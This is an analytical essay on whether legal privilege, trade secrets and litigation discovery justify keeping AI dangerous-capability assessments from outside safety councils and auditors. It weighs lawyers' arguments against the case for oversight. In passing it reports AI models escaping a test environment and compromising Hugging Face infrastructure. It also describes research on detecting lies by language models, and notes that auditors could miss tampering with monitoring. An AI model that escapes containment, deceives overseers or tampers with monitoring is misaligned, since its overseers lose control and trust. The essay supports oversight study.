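# Legal privilege, trade secrets and litigation discovery as reasons to restrict AI safety findings

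## The findings, the outsiders and the legal rules

Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. These tests and the written conclusions staff draw from them make up a capability assessment. Someone then has to decide who outside the company may read it. A company lawyer may advise against showing it to anyone, on the grounds that sharing it could waive attorney-client privilege, expose trade secrets or create evidence that could be obtained through discovery in a lawsuit.

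These arguments rest on US law, most of it federal and nearly all of it older than the AI industry. Whether they hold depends on which part of an assessment the lawyer is trying to restrict and who wants to see it.

### What an assessment contains

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a new model before release and finds that it gives real help with a dangerous biological task. The safety team writes a 30-page report so that management can decide whether to release the model. A five-member outside council, which the developer set up to advise it on safety, asks for a copy. The members have signed confidentiality agreements, and none of them is an employee, director or lawyer of the developer. Nobody has sued the developer over the model or threatened to.

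Suppose the first 14 pages contain raw results: scores, transcripts of the model's answers, and a description of how the testers worked. In the next nine, the team interprets these results, explaining why it thinks the help is real and how closely the test resembles what a malicious user could do. The next four contain a recommendation to hold the model back until it has stronger safeguards. In the last three, the general counsel, the company's chief in-house lawyer, sets out which reporting duties might apply and what liability the company would face if it released the model anyway.

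A judge could rule separately on whether each part of what everyone at the company would call "the report" is privileged. The general counsel's three pages are legal advice, which privilege is meant to protect. The 14 pages of results record facts, which it does not protect. The 13 pages in between are harder to classify, because a judgment about danger can serve the people running the product, the people advising on the law, or both. Courts have tests for such mixed purposes.

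Real documents divide along similar lines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors of AI companies write reports covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, but does not list legal advice. In cybersecurity, where companies have faced the same problem for longer, the *Commentary on Application of Attorney-Client Privilege and Work-Product Protection* (2020) from The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, separates vulnerability scans and penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into a system) from risk assessments, and both from papers for the board. The institute found only a few rulings on such documents at the time, but a substantial body of case law on product safety investigations.

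### Who might ask for it

The council in the example is one kind of outside overseer, a person or body that is not on a company's staff but has the job of judging the company's safety decisions. Non-employee directors, who sit on the board and vote, are another. Some companies also have trustees with powers over the board, such as choosing some of its members. Contracted evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models or review a developer's own tests. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute do similar work.

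The law treats some of these people as closer to the company than others. A corporation acts through its board, and the corporation is the lawyer's client, so a director can read the general counsel's three pages with much less risk to privilege than a council member can. A council's right to see anything may depend on what the company promised when it set the council up. Brundage and colleagues, whose many contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, write that third-party assessors get access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They propose that auditors give the full, unredacted report to the board, the executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else.

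### Discovery

Two of the three legal worries are about discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can compel the other, and third parties, to hand over relevant documents and testimony. The rules are in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A party may demand any information that is relevant to a claim or defense, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged, even if it would be inadmissible at trial. It can send the other side up to 25 written questions, which the recipient must answer under oath, normally within 30 days. It can also question witnesses in person and demand documents and electronic data. Rule 34 allows testing and sampling as well as copying, so a plaintiff might well try to get access to the model itself.

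A party to a lawsuit can also demand documents from people who are not part of it. In the example, a plaintiff who failed to get the report from the developer could demand the copies held by the five council members.

A company that withholds a privileged document in discovery must expressly claim the privilege and describe the document well enough for the other side to assess the claim, without revealing the protected content. A plaintiff suing over a later biological incident would therefore probably learn that an assessment existed, roughly when the team wrote it and who received it, without seeing its contents.

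### Attorney-client privilege

Attorney-client privilege keeps out of evidence confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)* of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines it only as the protection that "applicable law" provides for confidential communications between attorney and client, so judges have supplied the content. According to The Sedona Conference's summary, the privilege covers communications made in confidence among the client, the lawyer and those who properly act for either, if their predominant purpose is legal advice. An older list, from the United Shoe case, adds that no strangers may be present, the client must not be seeking help with a crime or tort, and the client must not have waived the protection. Courts across the country quote that list, according to a handbook from PLI, a legal education publisher. Whoever claims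 the privilege must prove that it applies, and courts read it narrowly because it deprives them of evidence.

The leading case on legal privilege for companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In January 1976, accountants auditing a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, found that it had paid foreign officials to secure government business. Upjohn's general counsel had a confidential questionnaire sent to managers abroad, and he and outside lawyers then interviewed the recipients and about 33 other officers and employees. The company voluntarily reported certain payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission and gave a copy of the report to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS then demanded the questionnaires and interview notes, and Upjohn refused.

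The appeals court had held that only the "control group", the senior people who direct the company's response to legal advice, could speak as the client. The Supreme Court rejected that test for federal courts. The justices reasoned that middle-level and junior employees can get a company into legal trouble and often know what happened, so a lawyer must be able to talk to them in confidence to advise the company properly. If an engineer at an AI developer describes a test result to the general counsel, at management's direction and so that the company can get legal advice, that communication can be privileged just as the chief executive's would be. A few states, including Illinois, still use the control-group test. State privilege law governs most state-law claims, even in federal court, and personal injury suits usually involve such claims.

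The appeals court had worried that a wider privilege would spread a "zone of silence" over corporate affairs. The Supreme Court replied that privilege covers communications but not the underlying facts. An Upjohn manager could refuse to reveal what he had written to Thomas, but he could not refuse to say whether he had paid an official merely because he had already told Thomas. The IRS had a list of the employees involved and had interviewed about 25 of them. The Court conceded that reading the lawyers' notes would have been more convenient for the IRS, but said this did not justify overriding the privilege.

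The same applies to the developer. Even if all 30 pages were privileged, which is a generous assumption, a plaintiff's lawyer could still put the lead tester under oath and ask whether the model had helped with the task, how often, and when management found out. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke advise companies on how to keep red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) under privilege. But they warn that opposing counsel can question employees even about capabilities the employees learned of only from a privileged report.

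Privilege can protect a document even when the facts it records are open to discovery, but some litigants argue that the document must be open too. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a Colorado case in which a former deputy sheriff alleged that her employer had failed to accommodate her hearing disability. She cited *Upjohn* in trying to get the notes of the lawyer who had investigated her claim. The law firm considers this a misreading. Under *Upjohn*'s reasoning, she could ask witnesses what had happened, but this did not entitle her to the lawyer's record of what they had told him in confidence.

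Privilege is worth having even though it hides no facts, because a witness testifying two years later will remember that the model did well on the test but not the details in 14 pages of scores and transcripts.

*Upjohn*'s distinction between facts and communications is also harder to apply to test results than to bribes. The bribes were paid before any lawyer got involved, and other people knew about them. When lawyers commission a test, the result may exist only in what the testers send them. A plaintiff would call that result a fact, the company would call it a communication, and *Upjohn* does not settle which is right.

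### Work product

The second protection comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947) and does not depend on anything the client told the lawyer. The case followed a fatal tugboat sinking. The tug owners' lawyer, Fortenbaugh, interviewed witnesses to prepare for possible litigation. The plaintiff demanded the written statements and an account of what witnesses had said orally. The owners and Fortenbaugh refused, and the trial court held them in contempt.

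The Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiff, though it accepted much of his argument. The justices agreed that discovery rules deserve broad and liberal treatment, and that a party can no longer block discovery by calling it a "fishing expedition". They also agreed that attorney-client privilege did not apply, since the information had come from outside witnesses. But the plaintiff had shown no need for the lawyer's files. He had sworn answers from the owners, the witnesses had testified publicly before steamboat inspectors, and he could talk to them himself. The Court warned that if lawyers had to hand over their preparation on demand, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". A court may still order a lawyer to produce relevant facts hidden in the lawyer's file if the other side cannot prepare its case without them.

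Rule 26(b)(3) now contains the doctrine, called work-product protection. It protects documents and other tangible things that a party or its representative, such as a lawyer, consultant or insurer, prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial. An opponent can still obtain the material by showing that it has a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. Even then, the judge must guard against disclosing what the lawyer or other representative thought about the case. In *Upjohn*, the U.S. Supreme Court called for a far stronger showing than ordinary need before anyone could see a lawyer's notes of what witnesses had said.

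The developer's report fits this rule badly because the team wrote it to inform a release decision, when nobody had a claim, and courts agree that the prospect of litigation must be more than speculative. The rule would better fit results from a second round of tests that the company's lawyers ordered to prepare a defense after someone had been hurt. A plaintiff might still get those results by showing need, particularly if the developer had since changed or withdrawn that version of the model and outsiders could no longer repeat the tests.

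### Waiver

Waiver is the loss of a protection, usually because its holder disclosed the material to someone outside the protected relationship. Privilege is more easily lost than work-product protection. According to The Sedona Conference, showing a privileged communication to any third party generally waives the privilege, with limited exceptions, while showing work product to a third party generally waives protection only if that party is an adversary or a conduit to one. The rules differ because privilege protects a confidence between lawyer and client, which ends when an outsider hears it, whereas work-product protection only has to keep one side's preparation from the other.

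Most US courts reject selective waiver, the idea that a company can show privileged material to one outsider and still withhold it from others. Showing one document may also waive privilege over related documents that the company never disclosed. If the council received all 30 pages, the developer's lawyers would fear that a later plaintiff could get the general counsel's three pages, and perhaps other advice on the same subject. Showing the council the 14 pages of results would waive nothing if those pages were never privileged and a court would have ordered the developer to produce them anyway.

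### Trade secrets

A trade secret is similar to property. Its owner can defend it against people who take or misuse it, but it does not exempt anyone from giving evidence. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) covers almost any business, scientific or technical information on two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, divides this definition into three elements: actual secrecy, reasonable measures, and value that comes from the secrecy.

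In the developer's report, the techniques that the testers used to draw out the model's abilities are more natural candidates for trade secret protection than the conclusion that the model is dangerous. If a plaintiff asks for those techniques, the company cannot refuse just by calling them secret. It can ask the judge for a protective order, which limits who may see documents produced in a lawsuit and how those people may use them. Rule 26(c) allows such orders for good cause and specifically lists trade secrets among the things they may protect.

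### The worry about attackers

Apart from any legal concerns, a developer may withhold findings because they could help an attacker. Transcripts of a model assisting with a dangerous biological task would be hazardous if they leaked, and each additional reader gives attackers another account to break into.

A company can cite both this danger and its legal exposure in the same refusal, but the two reasons apply to different pages. The sentence "the model gives real help" could be the most damaging line in a trial, yet an attacker would learn little from it beyond which model to try. The details in the transcripts matter most to someone who wants to carry out the task. Brundage and colleagues list intellectual property and security-sensitive information separately among the things an audit has to protect. One arrangement they suggest is to show certain material to only part of the audit team,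 on the company's premises, under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. The developer could do the same for its council, or cut the hazardous details and send the rest. Either step would reduce the danger, but the damaging sentence would stay in the report. If the company's lawyers still object to sending the edited version, they must be relying on privilege, trade secrets or the risk of a lawsuit.

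## The case for keeping findings under lawyers' control

The general counsel in the example could trust the council's members and accept the finding, but still refuse to send them the report. The argument for refusing starts with the claim that testers will look hard for dangerous abilities, and write frankly about what they find, only if they expect their words to stay within a small group. Business groups and law firms developed most of this argument in disputes over other products.

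### Candor needs a predictable privilege

One of the fullest recent statements of this argument is the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest US business federation, and NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses. They were supporting Meta, which wanted the District of Columbia's Court of Appeals to overturn orders to hand over its lawyers' advice about internal research. The court refused in July 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The trial judge had applied the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege does not cover communications used to further a crime or fraud or, in some courts, other serious misconduct. The two groups took no position on the lawsuit itself but were worried about how the orders would affect ordinary legal advice.

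The groups rely on a line from *Upjohn*: "An uncertain privilege ... is little better than no privilege at all." An engineer has to decide whether to tell the lawyer something awkward perhaps three years before a judge rules on whether the conversation was privileged. If the engineer cannot predict the ruling, it is safer to say less, even if the judge would have upheld the privilege. The groups add that companies should not have to "tread on uncertain ground twice", first over what the law requires and then over whether they can safely ask. AI developers are in much the same position, since courts have had little chance to decide what a developer owes to people harmed with its model's help.

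Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of corporations and defense lawyers, filed a brief in the same case. In its summary, *Misapplying the Crime-Fraud Exception Threatens the Attorney-Client Privilege*, LCJ says that corporations rely on "candid legal risk assessment" and need well-defined safeguards around it. LCJ wants courts to lift privilege only when there is evidence that the client hired the lawyer to further a crime or fraud and that the advice itself advanced it. LCJ also objects that the trial judge refused to consider the context of the lawyers' messages. Companies can hardly predict how a judge will read a message if they cannot explain why their lawyer wrote it.

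The Chamber and NetChoice expect that if privilege weakens, some managers will stop asking lawyers for advice and some companies will "self-censor internal or external communications". Self-censorship would be worse for AI safety, because a tester who leaves a bad result out of the write-up keeps it from management as well as from the council. The groups support their prediction with court opinions and a law review article, but cite no evidence of how employees behaved after an unfavorable ruling.

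Eichen and colleagues make a similar point about AI. Good red teaming produces extensive records, including messages between testers, the steps they took, attempted fixes and conclusions. Developers need these records to improve the model, but a company has less reason to create them if a plaintiff can later use them to prove that it knew about a flaw. The danger is greatest when the company found a problem and cannot show that it responded properly. At a 2026 security conference covered in TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law*, the consultant Kip Boyle warned that a finding the company chose not to fix could become a "smoking gun". If the developer in the example released the model against its own team's recommendation, the four pages containing that recommendation could be used as this kind of evidence.

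### Plaintiffs and companies pay different prices for discovery

The second argument is about the cost of discovery. The Chamber and NetChoice say plaintiffs often have unequal leverage because "their own discovery burdens are minimal, while corporate defendants face massive costs". Someone injured in an incident may have a few medical records and emails to hand over. The developer would have to search years of email, chat messages and test logs, and pay lawyers to check them for privileged material. It might settle a weak claim because settling costs less than discovery.

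The groups fear that plaintiffs will gain still more leverage if they can attack privilege just by alleging fraud. The company would then have to defend its lawyers' advice before defending itself on the merits. Sending the report to the council could start a similar dispute. The plaintiff would argue that the developer had waived privilege, both sides would litigate who had read which pages, and the five council members might each need a lawyer to respond to demands for their copies.

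The groups' brief gives no figures for these costs and cites no source for the imbalance. The imbalance is easy to believe when one person sues a large developer, but less so when two large companies with huge archives sue each other. Most of the cost would also arise even if the council had seen nothing, because the developer would still have to search its own files and produce whatever was not privileged. The argument supports avoiding an extra fight over waiver, but it gives much less reason to withhold pages that were never privileged.

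### One employee's words can become the company's position

Lawyers also worry about how employees write. The Chamber and NetChoice say in-house lawyers routinely review drafts for language that an opponent could distort, such as wording that presents "a single employee's speculation as the company's conclusion". They cite *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, which Katie Maechler, Stephanie Laws and Abigail Maier wrote for the Association of Corporate Counsel in 2023. As quoted in the brief, it advises writers who go beyond what they know to make clear that they are giving an opinion. An employee outside the legal team who writes "this is negligence", even in notes, may give the other side damning evidence. A legal manual that the groups also cite goes further, advising lawyers to tell managers to stop writing memos about a dispute altogether.

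The advice is older than the AI industry. In a seminar session titled "Taking Away Plaintiff's Exhibit A", Maskin (2012, *The Next Step In Creating a Culture of Risk Avoidance*) warned corporate lawyers that a poorly phrased email or memo can expose a company to liability and make a crisis worse.

Safety testing produces a lot of this kind of writing, because testers have to argue about ambiguous results. Suppose a biologist reads three transcripts and writes in a comment on a draft that releasing the model would be reckless. Two colleagues then show her that the model's answers contain an error that would cause anyone who followed them to fail, and she changes her mind. Her comment was useful to the team, but a jury might see it without the discussion that followed, and a council member who missed that discussion could misread it too.

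That is a good reason to share rough drafts only within a small group and to label opinions as opinions. It is a weaker reason to withhold the finished report, because the team has checked the wording and management has accepted it as the company's own.

### How counsel-directed testing works

Several law firms address these worries by selling counsel-directed testing, in which lawyers commission or supervise safety tests so that the results may be privileged. DLA Piper's *Your AI Legal Red Teaming Resource Center* advertises "Legal Red Teaming as a Service", and ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* offers "privileged and confidential assessments of AI risks" for flat fees, monthly retainers or hourly rates. Eichen and colleagues worked at Luminos.Law, a firm whose audit and testing processes ZwillGen now operates, according to ZwillGen's *Brenda Leong*. These lawyers know the practice well,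 but they also profit when companies decide that testing needs a lawyer.

Most of the work they describe has little to do with biological weapons. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025), a white paper marked as attorney advertising, lists a virtual shopping assistant, chatbots for patients and doctors, and a company-wide AI assistant among the tools the firm had tested for Fortune 100 and 500 clients. A developer could use the same arrangement to test for dangerous capabilities, though it would need different experts.

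Lawyers get involved before any testing starts. David Patariu, an attorney on the panel that TechTarget covered, said that a company which claims privilege after its engineers have finished will look as if it is "just trying to hide the documents". Boyle added that copying a lawyer on the emails does not fix this.

Eichen and colleagues recommend that an outside law firm, rather than the developer, hire and direct the testers. Ideally, they say, the outside lawyers would do the testing themselves. If the lawyers need other experts, they should choose a different vendor from the one that tests the product for business purposes. In the example, an outside firm might hire biologists to explain what someone could do with the model's answers, so that the lawyers could advise on liability.

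*Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes how DLA Piper's lawyers test a model. They list the areas of law that apply to the product and write prompts meant to draw out a violation in each. They ask the model the same question in different ways and score each answer from 1 (minimal legal risk) to 5 (critical risk). Another AI model generates thousands of variations on the prompts, and a model trained on the lawyers' scores grades the responses. The lawyers check a sample of those grades and report the riskiest answers to the developers.

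The law firm's engagement letter states that the testers are there to help the firm give legal advice. Eichen and colleagues also propose that the lawyers document how they relied on the results, and that the report tie each finding to a legal consequence. For example, a safety team might write that the model helped with seven of ten steps in a dangerous task. The lawyers' version would add what that result means for a negligence claim or a duty to notify the government.

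In *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*, the discovery lawyer Phil Favro suggests marking such documents "Privileged" and adding a sentence explaining their purpose when they are written. He draws this advice from a court's refusal to protect an OpenAI spreadsheet that had no such label. He warns companies against labeling ordinary business documents this way, because judges may then examine all their privilege claims more skeptically. Opening a chat channel for legal questions does not protect everything in it, since each message may have to qualify separately.

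**Limiting who receives the report.** Eichen and colleagues advise giving the results only to employees who need them to deal with the legal risks, keeping a list of those employees and telling them not to pass anything on. Workday, which makes hiring software, limited its bias-testing data to people "who need it for giving legal advice", and a federal magistrate judge accepted its privilege claim in May 2026. Favro, in *AI Governance*, suggests that other companies give access only to counsel and the technical experts working under them. Under that rule, the five council members would not see the results, and some of the developer's own safety staff might not either.

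**Keeping a separate business report.** A second team tests the model's performance and other nonlegal concerns, and its report is an ordinary business record. Eichen and colleagues take this design from the retailer Target, which ran separate business and legal investigations after a data breach. The company needs the business report to prove that it tests its products. Patariu expects regulators and boards to say, "Show me the documentation".

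The order of the tests affects what outsiders learn. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming for retail companies* offers to test and repair a system under privilege "without creating a potentially problematic regulatory or litigation record". The firm can then run a final test for a public or regulatory report. If the developer in the example did this, the council might read that the model refuses the biological task with its new safeguards. It would not learn that an earlier version gave real help, or how much now depends on those safeguards.

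A company has a further reason to keep control of its test results if it may later want to use them in its own defense. In *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, Cox (2026) tells in-house lawyers that relying on AI-based testing in this way commits a company to "a discoverability posture". The company should know beforehand who will run the tests, what they will log and how it will show that the record is complete.

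### Why not give overseers the facts and keep the advice?

One objection is that the developer does not have to choose between its lawyers and its council. The general counsel could remove the last three pages and send the 14 pages of results, so the council could judge the danger without reading any legal advice.

A cautious lawyer may doubt that facts and advice can be separated so cleanly, partly because the procedure above deliberately joins them. When the report ties every finding to a legal consequence, someone has to rewrite it before a council can have the findings alone. A plaintiff might also infer from the choice of tests where the lawyers thought the company was most exposed, for example if outside counsel ordered 40 tests on one pathogen and two on another. Favro writes that the judge in the Workday case distinguished the data from the bare facts in *Upjohn* because counsel had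 selected it and disclosing it could reveal their thinking.

Eichen and colleagues warn that disclosing even a summary could waive privilege over the findings behind it. The risk grows if the company seems to be releasing favorable results and holding back others, or if the summary includes details of the lawyers' analysis. They consider it safest to disclose nothing based on the privileged tests, and next safest to keep any disclosure brief and general. A council can do little with a general disclosure, such as a statement that testing took place and the company dealt with the issues.

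Some in-house lawyers say the boundary between business and legal advice is unclear even before anyone cuts pages. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Ruling Raises Business Fear of Legal Privileges Eroding* (2025) reports two groups' argument that the two are often hard to tell apart in fast-moving industries. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said in its *Amicus Brief, In re Express Scripts Inc* (2025) that companies seek legal advice to inform business decisions, and that lawyers' investigations are inherently legal work. The 13 middle pages of the developer's report are similarly hard to classify.

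The general counsel's position also encourages caution. The lawyer's duty is to the company, which may be unable to restore privilege once a judge finds it was waived. If the council makes a worse decision because it lacked the report, few people will trace that back to the lawyer.

These doubts are strongest when lawyers commissioned the only tests, and much weaker in the example, where the safety team tested to help management decide on a release and would have done so without any lawyer. The two-track design assumes that a company can keep business and legal testing separate. A developer that follows it could send the council the business report and withhold the legal one, provided that the business team had tested for the dangerous ability. If the lawyers took over all the biological testing, the business report would not cover the danger the council most needs to judge.

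## The case for showing findings to outside overseers

Suppose the general counsel sends the council a half-page summary instead of the report. The summary states that the company tested the model for biological risks, found some that needed attention and added safeguards, and that management now considers the model ready. Every sentence is true. The company then asks the council to endorse the release.

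A conscientious member would want to know how much help the model gave before the safeguards were added, how hard the testers tried to get around them, and whether anyone on the safety team still objects. The half page includes none of this information, so the council would be endorsing a judgment it could not check.

Brundage and colleagues similarly complain that outsiders can rarely tell from what a developer publishes exactly how it ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. The developer also has a conflict of interest, since it wants to release models quickly and has to decide which ones are too risky to release. Safety teams can come under pressure to test less or approve a model early. The paper compares this to the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, in which commercial pressure overrode safety concerns and regulators left too much certification to the manufacturer.

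There is some evidence that outsiders catch what developers miss. According to the same paper, government institutes in the UK and US found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. But those institutes tested the models themselves, so their success doesn't prove that a council would do as well by reading a report.

### The people at risk are not the client

The general counsel doesn't represent the people a biological attack would kill, and many of them may never have used the model. The company still has responsibilities to them. Tort law by default requires everyone to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) says that US courts judge negligence by whether a practice is reasonable, not merely whether it is common. A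 developer therefore couldn't justify keeping a finding secret just by pointing out that its competitors do the same.

A developer could meet this duty of reasonable care by following its safety team's recommendation, without showing the council the report or telling anyone else about it. The argument for sharing also depends on the premise that companies sometimes fail to act on a danger unless outsiders may find out about it.

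### The 6D effect

In *The 6D effect*, a 2023 post for the AI safety community, MIT computer scientist Stephen Casper argued that discovery can create this pressure. 6D stands for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers".

It is hard to hold a company liable for a danger if nobody can prove the company knew about it. Once an employee describes the danger in an email, a plaintiff can probably get that email through discovery after an accident and use it as proof. The managers who receive the email can foresee this, and they are more likely to deal with the danger because ignoring it now carries a greater risk of liability. Casper thinks a single email can be enough, especially if it comes from the company's own staff.

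In the example, the four pages recommending that the developer hold the model back have the same role as the email. Managers who expect a jury to read those pages will want a good reason before overruling the recommendation. If the pages are privileged, much of that pressure disappears. Sending the pages to the council would add to the pressure, because five outsiders would know if the company later gave a different account of what its team had found.

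Casper's best-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), in which Ford was liable for a fatal crash because its leaders had ignored warnings about the Pinto's fuel system. In *Product Liability and Safety*, the lawyers Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) describe plaintiffs in AI lawsuits who use internal documents, such as test data and early drafts of safety language, to argue that a company "chose speed to market over safety". But this supports only the first half of Casper's argument. Ford's leaders had the warnings and sold the car anyway, so the case is poor evidence that fear of discovery makes companies careful.

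A train engineer who commented on *The 6D effect* described an email pointing out that drivers could sound the horn more quietly than regulations allowed. New trains now have louder horns, which in the engineer's view saves no lives and annoys everyone living near the tracks, but spares the lawyers from having to defend the email. This is one anonymous anecdote. If it is typical, written warnings do lead companies to act, though sometimes they choose whatever makes the email harmless in court. An AI developer might similarly respond to a warning by making its model refuse ordinary biology questions.

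The weak point in Casper's argument is that a company can also protect itself by writing less down. Casper acknowledges that companies already do this and wants AI developers to adopt explicit policies of documenting every discussion of risk, but the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to adopt such a policy. Some commenters thought testimony could make up for missing records, since an engineer who warned the boss aloud can say so under oath. Others replied that the boss can claim not to remember.

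Casper returned to the problem with two coauthors in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), where they add "Deeds" and call it the 7D effect. They concede that without legal requirements developers have "a perverse incentive to intentionally suppress documentation of dangers". They don't think voluntary openness solves this, because a company can choose what to reveal. They want governments to require developers to write risk assessments and commission independent ones. Authorities would get the unredacted documents, and the public would get redacted versions. Courts could also compare a developer's documentation with its competitors', so a company that had written very little would stand out. When the paper was published in February 2025, the US had none of these requirements at the national level.

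They accept that such records could lead to more regulation and liability, which can hurt the industry. They answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers to act.

The 6D argument is therefore much stronger where the law requires companies to keep records. The council in the example is voluntary. The safety team has already written this year's report, but if sharing it leads to a lawsuit, the team might write only five pages next year.

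### What auditors would need to see

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the most advanced developers. At each higher level, auditors take less on trust and can rule out more kinds of error. Their cost estimates are loose.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
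| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of test logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full; training data; internal messages about safety; any decision they choose | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
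| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all these developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. When they published in January 2026, levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits.

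The council's half page is well below level 1. Giving members the 27 pages that contain no legal advice would be a big improvement, because they could follow the team's reasoning and see where it was weak. But they still couldn't tell whether the team had run the tests as described or left out the worst transcripts. Level 2 auditors can tell, because they rerun a sample of the company's own tests.

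Brundage and colleagues would still give most outsiders only a summary, but the auditor would state that it is fair. A council could reasonably rely on a summary if an independent expert had seen the evidence and vouched for it. It would have much less reason to rely on one approved only by the company's lawyers.

This arrangement works only if the auditor is independent. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard to show what can go wrong when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They say an auditor's pay should never depend on the findings, and at level 3 it should come from someone other than the company. They also say staff should have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Many experts on advanced AI own shares in the developers, and excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would let experts who disclose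 their shares work on an audit but not lead one.

According to the paper, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without a good reason. The council could similarly decline to endorse the release until it or an auditor it trusts has seen the results.

### How much access is enough

More access means more risk to trade secrets, so it matters how much auditors gain from it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the auditor's level of access to a model, the number of queries it could make and the size of its own network. The lowest level of access gave the auditor only the model's answers. Higher levels added the scores or probabilities behind those answers, and then the model's hidden layers, which are the internal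 stages of its computation.

One task resembles the council's problem. A simulated developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible, and the auditor had to detect the substitution. The researchers scored auditors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, no matter how many queries it made. Full access raised the score by roughly 0.19 on average.

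In a second task, the auditors had to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one hidden layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on, with the average score falling from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data.

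Access mattered least for the third task, estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. Deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger auditors.

A developer could protect its model's internals and offer more queries instead for some audits, but for others no number of queries would make up for the missing access. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should set access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. They didn't test for dangerous biological abilities, and they varied access to models rather than to documents, so their results apply to the council's report only by analogy.

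### Leaks and subpoenas

The general counsel might reply that each council member could leak the report or be subpoenaed for it. To prevent leaks, Brundage and colleagues suggest on-site reading, nondisclosure agreements and company-monitored devices for auditors. They also suggest making auditors liable for breaches and subject to professional sanctions. They also borrow the "clean team" from mergers, a group that can read confidential information but stays out of decisions where that information would create a conflict of interest.

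Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, penetration testers and potential buyers on terms like these. Letting five council members read 27 pages in a supervised room seems no more dangerous, provided someone first removes the details useful to an attacker.

Outside review is possible even after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. Such strict terms protect a company's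 secrets but make it hard to follow up on anything unexpected. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to change the scope as they learn more.

Subpoenas are harder to guard against, because a promise of confidentiality does not generally excuse anyone from giving evidence. Council members who read the report on site and took no copies would have little to hand over, but a plaintiff could still ask what they remembered. Auditors can't avoid keeping records, since Brundage and colleagues want them to document their evidence and reasoning well enough for another auditor to check them.

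Casper would see this exposure as an advantage, because a warning that can never reach a court puts less pressure on the company. The general counsel is unlikely to agree, since the client would bear that pressure. A lawyer is more likely to accept that the council's copies of pages that were never privileged add little risk.

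## Whether a capability assessment is privileged in the first place

The general counsel's worry about waiver applies only if the developer's report is privileged in the first place. In a dispute over why OpenAI had deleted two training datasets, a federal judge in New York ruled that the company did not waive privilege by giving a reason, because the reason revealed no legal advice (Stein, 2026, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

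The safety team wrote the developer's report for management, and no lawyer had asked for it, so everything except the general counsel's three pages is hard to present as a communication between client and lawyer. Courts do protect some messages between nonlawyers, for example when one employee passes on a lawyer's advice or collects facts that a lawyer has requested. When a lawyer did ask for a report, the parties usually dispute its purpose.

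### Documents with two purposes

Testing a model for a dangerous ability can help managers decide whether to release it and help lawyers decide whether the company must notify the government. US courts disagree about how much legal purpose a document with both uses needs to be privileged.

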